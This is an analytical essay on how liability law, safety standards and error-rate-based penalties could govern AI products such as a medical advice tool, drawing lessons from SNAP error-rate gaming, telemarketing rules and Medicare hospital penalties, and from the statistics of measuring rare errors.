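Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can afford to pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their risks better than regulators do, which favours liability. But a company that expects to escape some lawsuits, or to go bankrupt, will take too little care, which favours regulation.

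Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets this out formally. Under liability, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

This adds two variables to the earlier sum: q, the chance that the victim sues, and y, the company's assets, which limit how much of the harm h it can pay for. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the company spends too little on care. A regulator can require a level of care, but it can't observe each company's h, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

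Suppose three medical tools each have the same choices as before. Spending $0, $10m, $25m or $60m on care leaves 1,000, 400, 200 or 100 people injured. The first tool handles minor complaints, and its average injury costs $30,000. The second is the tool from the earlier example, whose average injury costs $100,000. The third advises on emergencies, and its average injury costs $400,000. Each company is strictly liable, but only half of the victims sue.

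| Tool | Best spending | Liability alone | Regulation alone ($25m standard) | Both ($10m standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor complaints | $10m | $0 | $25m | $10m |
| General advice | $25m | $10m | $25m | $10m |
| Emergencies | $60m | $25m | $25m | $25m |
| Total cost of care and injuries | $167m | $185m | $181m | $177m |

Using both regulation and liability gives the lowest achievable total, and the best standard is then laxer than it would be under regulation alone. The $10m standard stops the first company from doing nothing, and the threat of lawsuits makes the third spend more than the standard requires. Shavell proves that this holds generally unless lawsuits are so rare, or companies so poor, that liability never pushes any company above the standard. In that case, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

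Suppose lawmakers keep the $10m standard but promise that no one can sue a company that meets it. All three companies spend $10m. The emergency tool injures 400 people instead of 200, and the total cost rises to $242m, which is worse than having no standard. So a minimum standard that works well alongside lawsuits can do harm when it replaces them. The FDA's 510(k) review looks like that kind of minimum. If Congress extended Riegel's protection to devices cleared through 510(k), the review would have to become much stricter.

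Full protection also gives a company less reason to look for new dangers. A company that owes nothing for errors within the standard gains little from learning that its tool gives bad advice about one drug, and it may lose its approval if it reports the problem. Reputation and competition still give it a reason to look, but patients can rarely see the error rates.

Giving no protection has drawbacks too. A company may meet an expensive standard and then face a jury that ignores it. A reader of Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gave the example of American carmakers, who complain that they follow international software safety standards to sell in Europe and still get sued at home. If a standard is optional and brings no legal benefit, fewer companies will follow it.

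### Partial protection

Several American states have tried something in between.

| Protection for a company that complies | Example | What an injured person can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Fully reviewed devices, under Riegel | Damages, if the maker broke the FDA's rules |
| Rebuttable presumption that it isn't liable | Texas, for products that meet federal safety standards | Full damages, after proving that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld information |
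| No punitive damages | Ohio, for drugs and devices approved by the FDA | Full compensation |
| Complete, unless the maker deceived the regulator | Michigan until 2024, for approved drugs | Full damages, if the exception applies |

A rebuttable presumption makes a victim less likely to win but still leaves them a chance, so in Shavell's model it reduces q. Its effect depends on who holds the evidence. Someone hurt by a chatbot would struggle to prove that a national error standard was too lax if only the developer had the logs. The presumption would be fairer if the developer had a duty to disclose them, like the one in the new European directive.

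Protecting a company only from punitive damages does the least harm to its incentive to take care, because the company still pays for every injury for which it is liable. This protection also removes the least predictable part of what the company owes. In the Miami case about Tesla's Autopilot, it would have cut the award against Tesla from $243m to $43m. But punitive damages can make up for the compensation that goes unpaid when victims never sue, so without punitive damages a company may spend too little on care.

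Denying protection to companies that conceal dangers directly addresses the reporting problem, but Michigan's experience shows how easily this exception can fail. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that patients couldn't sue a company for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. A federal appeals court then decided that Michigan patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud, which it rarely does. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four on the question. Michigan eventually repealed the whole protection.

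An AI law should therefore let the court hearing the case decide what the company hid. But the exception still wouldn't apply to a developer that never looked for problems. Protection could instead depend on the company counting its errors and publishing the results, so that a company that didn't look would also lose protection.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals avoids much of this difficulty because its safeguards don't depend on protecting the company from patients' lawsuits. The state relaxed its rules about who may renew a prescription, and in January 2026 it announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers and ADHD medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class by itself. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance to pay for the AI's mistakes.

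The checks can catch only high error rates. Even if doctors found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12,000 mistakes in a million renewals. The insurance therefore has to cover errors that the staged checks are too small to detect, which gives the insurer a reason to keep monitoring after the doctors stop checking.

### The proposals for AI

Ball suggests two compromises for AI. In one, developers accept a central regulator, perhaps like the FDA, in exchange for full protection or firm limits on liability. In the other, industry or a standards body writes best practices, and companies that follow them are protected. He prefers the second in one respect, because a start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. He expects lawsuits to weaken the protection over time.

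The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their tools. The developer would have to publish an explanation of how the model works and where it fails, and update it within 30 days of finding a significant new problem. The developer would lose protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. The bill sets no limit on errors, so a developer could publish a high error rate and still qualify, leaving the patient to sue the doctor. The bill wouldn't cover the medical tool, because its users are patients.

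California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend against injury claims. The organisations would have written the standards, so one of them could in principle have set a maximum error rate. But they would also have depended on developers choosing them, which would have given them a reason to be lenient. In Illinois, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported would have shielded developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophes if they published safety reports and hadn't acted recklessly. Other states have considered bills that would increase liability.

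Colorado went furthest toward this kind of protection with its 2024 AI Act, which would have presumed that companies had taken reasonable care to avoid discrimination if they followed its requirements. The state replaced that act in 2026. Under the new law, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers and deployers split liability according to their relative fault in discrimination claims over decisions that automated systems materially influence. If a biased hiring tool costs an applicant $100,000 and the developer is 30% to blame, the developer owes $30,000 and isn't liable for its customer's share.

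The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them. As of early December 2026, neither the federal proposals nor the California and Illinois bills appear to have become law.

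An override could affect lawsuits less than the word suggests. The House's freeze exempted laws that apply to everyone, which would probably have preserved ordinary negligence and product liability claims. An override that did block those claims would go further than Riegel, which protects a device only after the FDA has examined it in detail, because developers would be protected without any equivalent review.

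Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that the ordinary law of injuries, contracts and fraud can already handle new technology, and he would rather have no new regulators or special rules for AI. He expects the largest companies to shape any AI statute to suit themselves, and regulators to settle on answers before anyone understands the questions. Companies could also weaken an error standard, because they hold most of the data needed to set it. This is a reason to let victims sue companies that meet the standard, since a weakened standard does far more damage if it also blocks lawsuits.

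## What has happened where the law already charges by error rate?

American governments have for years tied money to error rates in food aid, telemarketing and hospital care. In food aid, the people who made the errors also counted them.

### Food aid and the payment error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps poor households buy groceries. It paid $95.8bn to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025, according to Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*. The federal government pays for the benefits, but states decide who gets them and how much. Each state audits a random sample of its own cases, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-audits some of them and adjusts the result. The payment error rate is

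(overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid

If a household should get $300 a month and gets $400 or $200, the error is $100. Auditors ignore mistakes of $58 or less, as long as the household was eligible. The national error rate for 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1bn in wrong payments, which USDA (2026) calls "significant waste". The rate includes honest mistakes by caseworkers and applicants, so it doesn't measure fraud.

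Under the *Food and Nutrition Act of 2008* (2019), a state becomes liable if its error rate very probably exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. It then owes a tenth of the amount by which its wrong payments exceed 6% of benefits. A state that pays out $2bn a year in benefits with a 12% error rate would owe $12m. USDA lets the state spend half of that on fixing the causes of its errors and holds the other half at risk. Five states faced a penalty on their 2024 figures, according to USDA.

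Until 2018, states with the lowest or most improved error rates also earned bonuses. Between 2004 and 2015, USDA awarded more than $220m in bonuses and assessed almost $27m in penalties, so states had much more to gain from a very low error rate than to lose from a high one.

### How states lowered their reported rates

Those figures come from a 2015 audit by the department's inspector general, USDA OIG, which visited eight states. Seven had hired consultants to lower their error rates, as had some counties in the eighth, California. Reported rates in the seven states fell by an average of 55%.

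| State | Year it hired a consultant | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% (provisional) |

The consultants mostly trained the auditors rather than the caseworkers who made the mistakes. In one case, an auditor found that a household had received too much because it had underreported its income. The auditor then helped the household find prescription costs it had never claimed, which made the error smaller. Another state sent 53 cases with errors to a review committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them. The state's error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%.

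Some of these corrections may have been accurate, but auditors gave the extra scrutiny only to cases with an error, so it could only lower the rate. USDA's food aid agency objected that the audit hadn't documented other reasons for the drops. The inspector general replied that it had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops.

Competition for bonuses also spread the practice. Officials in two states said they had hired consultants to keep up with other states, and one state's SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money". The penalty rule added to the pressure because it compares each state's error rate with the national average. When some states understate their errors, the average falls, and an honest state can end up above 105% of it even if its own error rate hasn't risen.

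The government pursued the states under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for federal money. The Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* lists practices that Wisconsin admitted, including asking recipients leading questions and discouraging them from cooperating so that it could drop their cases from the sample. Wisconsin had received three years of bonuses it wasn't entitled to.

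By August 2021, eight state agencies and the consultant, Julie Osnes, had settled; Osnes paid $751,571. The Justice Department's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* reports a total recovery of more than $67 million. The Tennessee settlement, unlike Wisconsin's, resolved only allegations.

The problem went well beyond those eight. USDA's *SNAP Non-Discretionary Quality Control Provisions of the Agricultural Improvement Act of 2018* (2021) reports that reviews found 42 of the 53 state agencies underreporting errors. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* notes that the national error rate for 2014 was 3.66%, and that seven of the eight states with the lowest rates were Osnes's clients. USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. After USDA tightened the audits, the rate for 2017 was 6.3%.

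The inspector general recommended that USDA consider having federal staff or an independent contractor do all the auditing, as a National Academy panel had urged in 1987. States still do the first round of auditing. The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations now at least partly counters one of Wisconsin's tricks by raising a state's error rate if the state completes less than 98% of its required sample.

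### A much larger charge, with steps

In July 2025 Congress required states to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027, with each state's share depending on its error rate in an earlier year. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts the states in each cost-share band, based on their 2025 rates.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly bill for a state that pays out $2bn | States |
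|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100m | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200m | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300m | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% (temporary exemption) | 0% | $0 | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

The state with a 12% error rate would owe $300m under this penalty, on top of the $12m it would still owe under the older one. An excess-harm rule with a benchmark of 6% would charge it $120m, the full value of the wrong payments above the benchmark.

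The steps in the cost share matter as much as its size. If the state's error rate rises from 9.9% to 10.1%, it makes $4m more in wrong payments and owes another $100m. If its rate falls from 13% to 10.5%, it prevents $50m of wrong payments but saves nothing on the cost share. Our Tupelo's *Mississippi makes fewer errors in SNAP program* reports that Mississippi has improved but still expects to owe at least $80m, and $120m if its rate worsens. Audits of a few hundred cases can't reliably show which side of a threshold a state is on. The older rule allowed for this uncertainty, but the new one doesn't.

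The temporary exemption for the states with the highest error rates is even odder, because a state at 13.2% would do better in the first years by making slightly more mistakes, on the 2026 figures in OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). The exemption reportedly helped win the votes of Alaska's senators. Alaska's rate was over 23%. OPB's article lists Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington, D.C. as the others that qualify.

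### Households that are hard to get right

A wrongly refused household doesn't count towards the payment error rate, because the state paid it nothing. Critics therefore expect states to cut errors by turning people away. Corinth shows that the incentive is more selective than that. Adding a household lowers the state's rate if

expected error for the household / its benefit < the state's current error rate

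Suppose a state's error rate is 10%. A pensioner with a fixed income gets $200 a month, with an expected error of $4, or 2%. A waiter whose hours change every week gets $300, with an expected error of $45, or 15%. (These figures are invented.) Enrolling the pensioner lowers the state's rate and enrolling the waiter raises it, although both are entitled to help. Overpaying an eligible household by $58 also lowers the rate, because auditors ignore the error but count the extra $58 in the total paid.

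The maker of a medical advice tool could lower its error rate in the same way, by refusing hard questions and encouraging easy ones, such as those about hay fever.

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026) attributes the decline at least partly to the financial pressure on states. It also reports about 100 state bills responding to the 2025 law, many of which would make applying harder.

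If the charge caused caseloads to fall, they should have fallen further in states that the temporary rules give a stronger reason to cut their error rates. Corinth tested for this pattern and didn't find it. The charge may still have contributed, because every state knew it would eventually have to pay, and the test can't detect a response common to all states. But the 2025 law also extended work requirements and removed some refugees from the programme, which would have reduced caseloads anyway.

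USDA does audit refusals. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) reports that 43.81% of the sampled denials and terminations in 2024 contained errors. That figure includes procedural mistakes, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the people refused were eligible. States pay large penalties for their payment error rate but none for this one.

The charge may never take effect in its present form. On 6 December 2026 the leaders of the congressional agriculture committees released a draft farm bill that would delay it from fiscal year 2028 to 2030, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* argues that the charge is already making states check eligibility more carefully. That may be true, but stricter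 checks can also remove eligible people from the program.

### Telemarketing, where both rules apply

Telemarketers use software that dials more numbers than there are sales staff free to talk, because most people don't answer. When too many people answer, some of them hear nothing. Under American rules, a call counts as abandoned if no salesperson comes on within two seconds of the greeting.

In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed companies to abandon up to 3% of the calls that a person answers, rather than banning abandoned calls outright, which would have ended this kind of dialling. The industry's own guideline was 5%. The company must also let the phone ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings, play a recorded message saying who called, and keep records. Calls that reach an answering machine don't count, so a company can't lower its abandonment rate by calling when nobody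 is home.

The FTC at first applied its 3% limit on abandoned calls to each day. Small campaigns complained that a few unlucky minutes could put them over the limit, and since 2008 companies have measured the rate over 30 days. But the FTC kept a separate limit for each sales campaign, partly because a company with one overall limit could have concentrated its abandoned calls on the customers it valued least. Koopman and Widen object to fleet averages for much the same reason.

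Companies have adapted with dialling software that lets a manager set a maximum abandonment rate and adjusts its speed to stay under it. This limits the nuisance, but a company at 2.9% gains nothing by going lower. Ofcom, the British regulator, also used a 3% threshold but dropped it in 2017 so that it could act against companies below it.

For other unlawful calls, the law sets damages per call. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a person who gets a recorded sales call on a mobile phone that they didn't agree to can claim $500 without proving any loss, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under this law.

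If a million people answer a company's calls, it can therefore hang up on 30,000 of them without penalty. It would owe at least $15m for playing 30,000 unwanted recordings. The total becomes very large if a single case covers everyone called.

| Case | Unlawful calls | Damages at the price set by statute or jury | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer v. Dish Network | 51,119 | $61m, at $1,200 a call | The appeal court upheld it in 2019 |
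| Wakefield v. ViSalus | 1.85 million | $925m, at $500 a call | In 2022 the appeal court told the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally large |
| Golan v. FreeEats | 3.2 million | $1.6bn, at $500 a call | The trial judge cut it to $10 a call, or $32m, and the appeal court agreed in 2019 |

Hardly anyone would sue over the actual loss from an annoying phone call, so a fixed price of $500 has the advantage of giving people and their lawyers a reason to. But Congress chose that amount, and nothing ties it to the harm. Per-incident liability for an AI system's errors would normally follow the actual loss, so it wouldn't produce totals like these unless a legislature set a fixed sum per error.

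The strict rule also penalizes honest mistakes. A bank may have a customer's permission to call a number that now belongs to somebody else. The FCC estimates that Americans give up about 35 million numbers a year, which phone companies then reassign. In 2015 the FCC allowed callers one call to each reassigned number without liability, but a court struck that down in 2018. The FCC then set up a database of disconnected numbers, which opened in 2021. A caller that checks the database and gets a wrong answer is protected, but a caller is still liable for mistakes it could have avoided by checking.

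Neither rule does much to stop fraudulent callers, many of whom are overseas and have no assets that a court can reach. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion automated calls in 2024, some of them lawful.

### Hospital readmissions

Since October 2012 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, has paid less to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. It started with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added three more conditions. For each one, Medicare calculates an excess readmission ratio: the hospital's readmissions divided by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. Under the original formula, the charge for a condition was

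payments for that condition × (ratio − 1)

if the ratio was above 1, and nothing otherwise. Medicare converts the sum into a percentage cut in all its payments to the hospital, up to a maximum of 3%.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 heart failure patients at $8,000 each. Medicare expects 40 to be readmitted, and 46 are. That is 15% more than expected, so the charge is 15% of $1.6m, or $240,000. This works out to $40,000 for each of the six extra readmissions, five times what Medicare pays for one. The multiple is one divided by the expected readmission rate, here 20%. If hospitals improved until the expected rate was 10%, the charge for each extra readmission would be ten times what Medicare pays for one. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, criticised this effect in 2013.

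The benchmark also moves with the average, so some hospitals are always above it, however much they all improve. In fiscal year 2023 Medicare cut payments to 2,273 hospitals by an average of 0.43%, which saved about $320m. With a moving benchmark, the regulator doesn't need to know what rate is achievable, because it can use other hospitals' results. But this assumes the hospitals treat similar patients. Hospitals serving poor areas lost more money at first, and since 2019 Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of poor patients.

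Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the readmission rate for the first three conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% between 2007 and 2015, while the rate for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. Part of the improvement probably came from a change in record-keeping. Around 2011 Medicare began accepting up to 25 diagnoses on each electronic claim, instead of about ten. Hospitals listed more illnesses, which required no cheating, so their patients looked sicker and Medicare expected more of them to return. Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this change accounted for about half of the improvement in the targeted conditions.

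A returning patient also doesn't count as a readmission if the hospital treats them in its emergency department and sends them home, or keeps them for "observation". Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found in 2019 that total returns within 30 days, including those visits, had gone up.

Doctors have argued most about whether Medicare's readmission penalties increased deaths. A patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission, and Medicare penalizes hospitals much less for high death rates than for high readmission rates. A 2018 study of about 8 million hospital stays by Wadhera and colleagues found that after Congress announced the penalties, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than before for heart failure and began to rise for pneumonia. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were sending sick people away.

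But deaths after heart failure were already rising before the announcement. In a study that same year, Rohan Khera and colleagues found that the monthly trend did not change when the programme was announced or when it began. In 2021 the economist Atul Gupta compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalties with hospitals that had less to lose, which better isolates the effect of the penalties. He found that they reduced both readmissions and deaths among heart attack patients, though part of the fall in readmissions came from hospitals becoming choosier about admitting returning patients. On balance, the evidence suggests that the programme did not cause a large rise in deaths, but it doesn't rule out harm to heart failure patients.

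There is better evidence of surgeons avoiding hard cases in New York and Pennsylvania, which published surgeons' death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s but attached no fines to them. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker heart patients did worse as a result.

### Infections and other harm in hospital

A separate Medicare programme scores hospitals on infections and other complications that patients get during their stay. Each year since October 2014, the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals have lost 1% of their Medicare payments. A hospital with $100m of those payments loses $1m if it falls just inside that quarter and nothing if it falls just outside. Because the penalty depends on how hospitals rank against each other, a quarter of them would still lose the 1% even if every hospital halved its infections.

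In 2019, Roshun Sankaran and colleagues compared hospitals on either side of the penalty cutoff in the programme's first year. The penalised hospitals did not later have fewer complications, readmissions or deaths than those that had narrowly escaped a penalty. This shows only that receiving a penalty didn't improve hospitals near the cutoff. The threat of a penalty may have made all hospitals more careful.

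Medicare had already tried charging for each incident. In October 2008 it stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain avoidable complications, such as catheter infections. Grace Lee and colleagues found in 2012 that this had no measurable effect on infection rates in 398 hospitals, but Teresa Waters and colleagues, using other data, found in 2015 that it had reduced two kinds of catheter infection by about a tenth. Hospitals didn't have to compensate the patient and lost only the extra payment, which was often small or nothing because the patient's other illnesses had already put the bill in the highest band.

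## Can an error rate be measured well enough to attach money to it?

Food aid errors and hospital readmissions are common, which makes them easier to count than the errors of most AI products. About a tenth of food aid money goes out wrongly, so a sample of 1,000 cases contains many mistakes. The medical advice tool seriously harms one user in 5,000. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of its answers would have about an 80% chance of finding no serious error, and would learn little from finding none.

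### How many uses somebody has to check

When a check of n answers finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications. The 1.2% for Utah's prescription renewals comes from this rule, with n = 250.

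To show that the medical tool harms fewer than 200 people per million, reviewers would have to check 15,000 answers and find no serious error. A tool that harms 100 per million, half the limit, would still fail that test 78% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2016, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It works out how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show how its safety compares with that of American drivers. At the time, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million test miles.

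| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

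A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 years to cover the shortest distance in the deaths column and 500 to cover the longest. Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that developers had no practical way to prove safety before release, but could probably do it easily once the cars were in wide use.

That has turned out to be right for injuries. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles exceed every distance in the injuries column but fall just short of the smallest distance for deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below human drivers' could fail the 275-million-mile test, because it would have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance.

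Waymo's gap over human drivers is so large that it shows up quickly. Close calls take far more data. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 20 serious errors per 100,000 uses, which is the medical tool's rate, and wants to catch a tool that makes 25. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a tool that is exactly at the limit, and wants an 80% chance of catching the worse one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, gives the formula:

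N = ((1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the rate at the limit, p₁ is the worse rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 535,000 uses, and somebody has to check every one. If a doctor takes ten minutes over each answer and costs $100 an hour, the checking costs about $9m. If the tool has a million uses a year, the 50 extra injuries that the regulator is looking for do $5m of harm.

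### Complaints and audits

Regulators seldom check random samples on that scale. They mostly wait for reports, and most harm goes unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that people in the UK formally reported 10% or less of harmful drug reactions, and *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) puts the unreported share as high as 94%. Severe reactions aren't necessarily reported more often. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of a reaction that makes the skin peel away, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them.

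Because so many errors go unreported, one product may have more reports than another only because its users report more often. If the medical tool harms 400 people and 10% of them complain, the regulator sees 40 errors. If a rival harms 200 people but makes complaining easy, so that 30% do, the regulator sees 60 errors and the rival looks worse. A charge based on complaints would therefore reward the first company for making it hard to complain.

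A recorded error rate can change a lot even when the true rate doesn't, as hospital records show. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that about half the cases of harm federal inspectors identified in their own review were missing from the hospitals' records, often because staff hadn't regarded them as harm. In the inspectors' 2012 report, the missing share was 86%, according to TechTarget. If patients had suffered the same amount of harm in both periods, recorded harm would still have more than tripled, from 14% of the true total to 51%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals told outside authorities about only 5 of the 15 recorded events they were required to report.

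The FDA's data on AI devices are no better. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. Those devices may be worse, people may use them more, or their makers may report more diligently. The database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. Two deaths were reported, and neither report gave any sign that the device was to blame.

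A random audit avoids this bias because the auditors pick cases without knowing which went wrong, but it finds few errors. In 50,000 randomly chosen answers from the medical tool, auditors should expect ten serious errors, and a count of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 96 to 368 per million.

Software could screen all million answers and pass the 10,000 most suspicious to doctors. It would be hard to know how many errors the screen missed. If doctors also checked 15,000 of the answers it had cleared and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 198 missed errors among the 990,000 cleared. Auditors could instead plant dangerous answers and count how many the screen catches, which works as long as the planted errors resemble real ones.

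Complaints still help identify what kinds of error to look for. They can also reveal harm that transcripts usually don't show. A doctor reading a chat can tell that the advice was dangerous, but not whether the patient stayed at home because of it.

### What counts as an error, and as a use

The measured error rate depends on which errors the regulator counts. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study from 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, 67 of which reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failures after 14 days and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the AI. The error rate is therefore 7.8% if the regulator counts bad recommendations, 4.6% if it counts those that reached the notes, and possibly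 close to zero if it counts serious injuries. Bad recommendations are the easiest to count, but charging for them all would make the developer pay for mistakes that a clinician caught.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If every serious error counts the same, a company gains as much from preventing a broken wrist as from preventing a death. Weighting errors by their cost fixes this but makes the measurement less precise. Suppose 190 of the tool's 200 injuries cost about $53,000 each and the other ten are deaths that cost $1m each, for the same $20m in total. Chance would typically move that total by about $3.2m a year, compared with $1.4m if every injury cost $100,000. The regulator would need about five times as much data for the same precision, because half the money depends on ten deaths.

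The denominator is easy to manipulate too. If the developer makes its tool reply in two short messages instead of one long one, the number of answers doubles and the error rate halves. Counting patients or conversations instead would prevent this, but the developer could still lower the rate by adding easy conversations, such as ones about hay fever.

Honest analysts can also choose the wrong unit. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company that compared its own cars' crashes per mile with the first rate would look twice as dangerous as the average driver when it was just as safe. For every million miles driven in the US in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Corrections for missing data also affect the result. Waymo assumes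 that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and without that correction its 82% advantage over them in injury crashes would be about 74%.

### What an average hides

A good average can hide a group that the tool serves badly, like the people who asked about one rare drug in the earlier example, and finding such groups takes even more data. Suppose 2% of the tool's users write in a language it handles poorly, and it harms them at four times the usual rate. Their 20,000 questions a year would lead to 16 injuries instead of four. An audit of 50,000 answers would include only 1,000 of those questions and would probably find one error or none. If the regulator compared 100 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five would fail by chance.

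Rare errors are easier to measure when a regulator knows which situations to test. University of York's *How safe is safe enough* (2020) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that tends to misclassify highway construction workers. The flaw would barely change the car's crash rate, because most miles of highway have no construction workers, but courts and the public are unlikely to tolerate it. A regulator can test that situation directly, or put 10,000 questions to the medical tool in the neglected language, instead of waiting for cases to turn up in a random sample. This works only for problems that somebody has thought of. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention a health algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of their need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

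Repeated failures also undermine the sample-size formulas, which assume that errors happen independently. Koopman and Widen point out that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many crashes at once. If each fault in the medical tool causes ten injuries, 200 injuries are only as informative as 20 independent ones, and the regulator would need ten times as many uses for the same precision.

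### Updates and changing users

An error rate describes one version of a product, and AI developers release new versions often. The York article notes that developers would have to repeat road tests every time they changed the system. Waymo combines all its software releases in its published figures because dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics. That is reasonable for estimating its overall effect on road safety, but it can hide a bad release. The 2025 update that led cars to pass stopped school buses would hardly change figures that cover several years.

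If the medical tool's developer updates it every two months, each version answers about 167,000 questions. Even if doctors checked every answer, they would have an 80% chance of detecting that a version exceeds the limit only if it made about 29 or more serious errors per 100,000 answers, which is almost 50% above the limit. The developer could save much of the work by giving the old and new versions the same questions and having doctors check only the answers that differ.

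A product's users can change while its software stays the same. If people start bringing emergencies to a tool that its maker tested on minor complaints, the tested error rate no longer applies. This is called drift. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US veterans' health system whose alarms became less reliable over time, with more false positives.

### Why test scores flatter

Testing before release avoids some of these problems because the tester chooses the questions and knows the answers. But products often do better in tests than in use, as the eye test's software did. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, a 2026 review counted 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, and only 19 were randomised trials that followed real patients.

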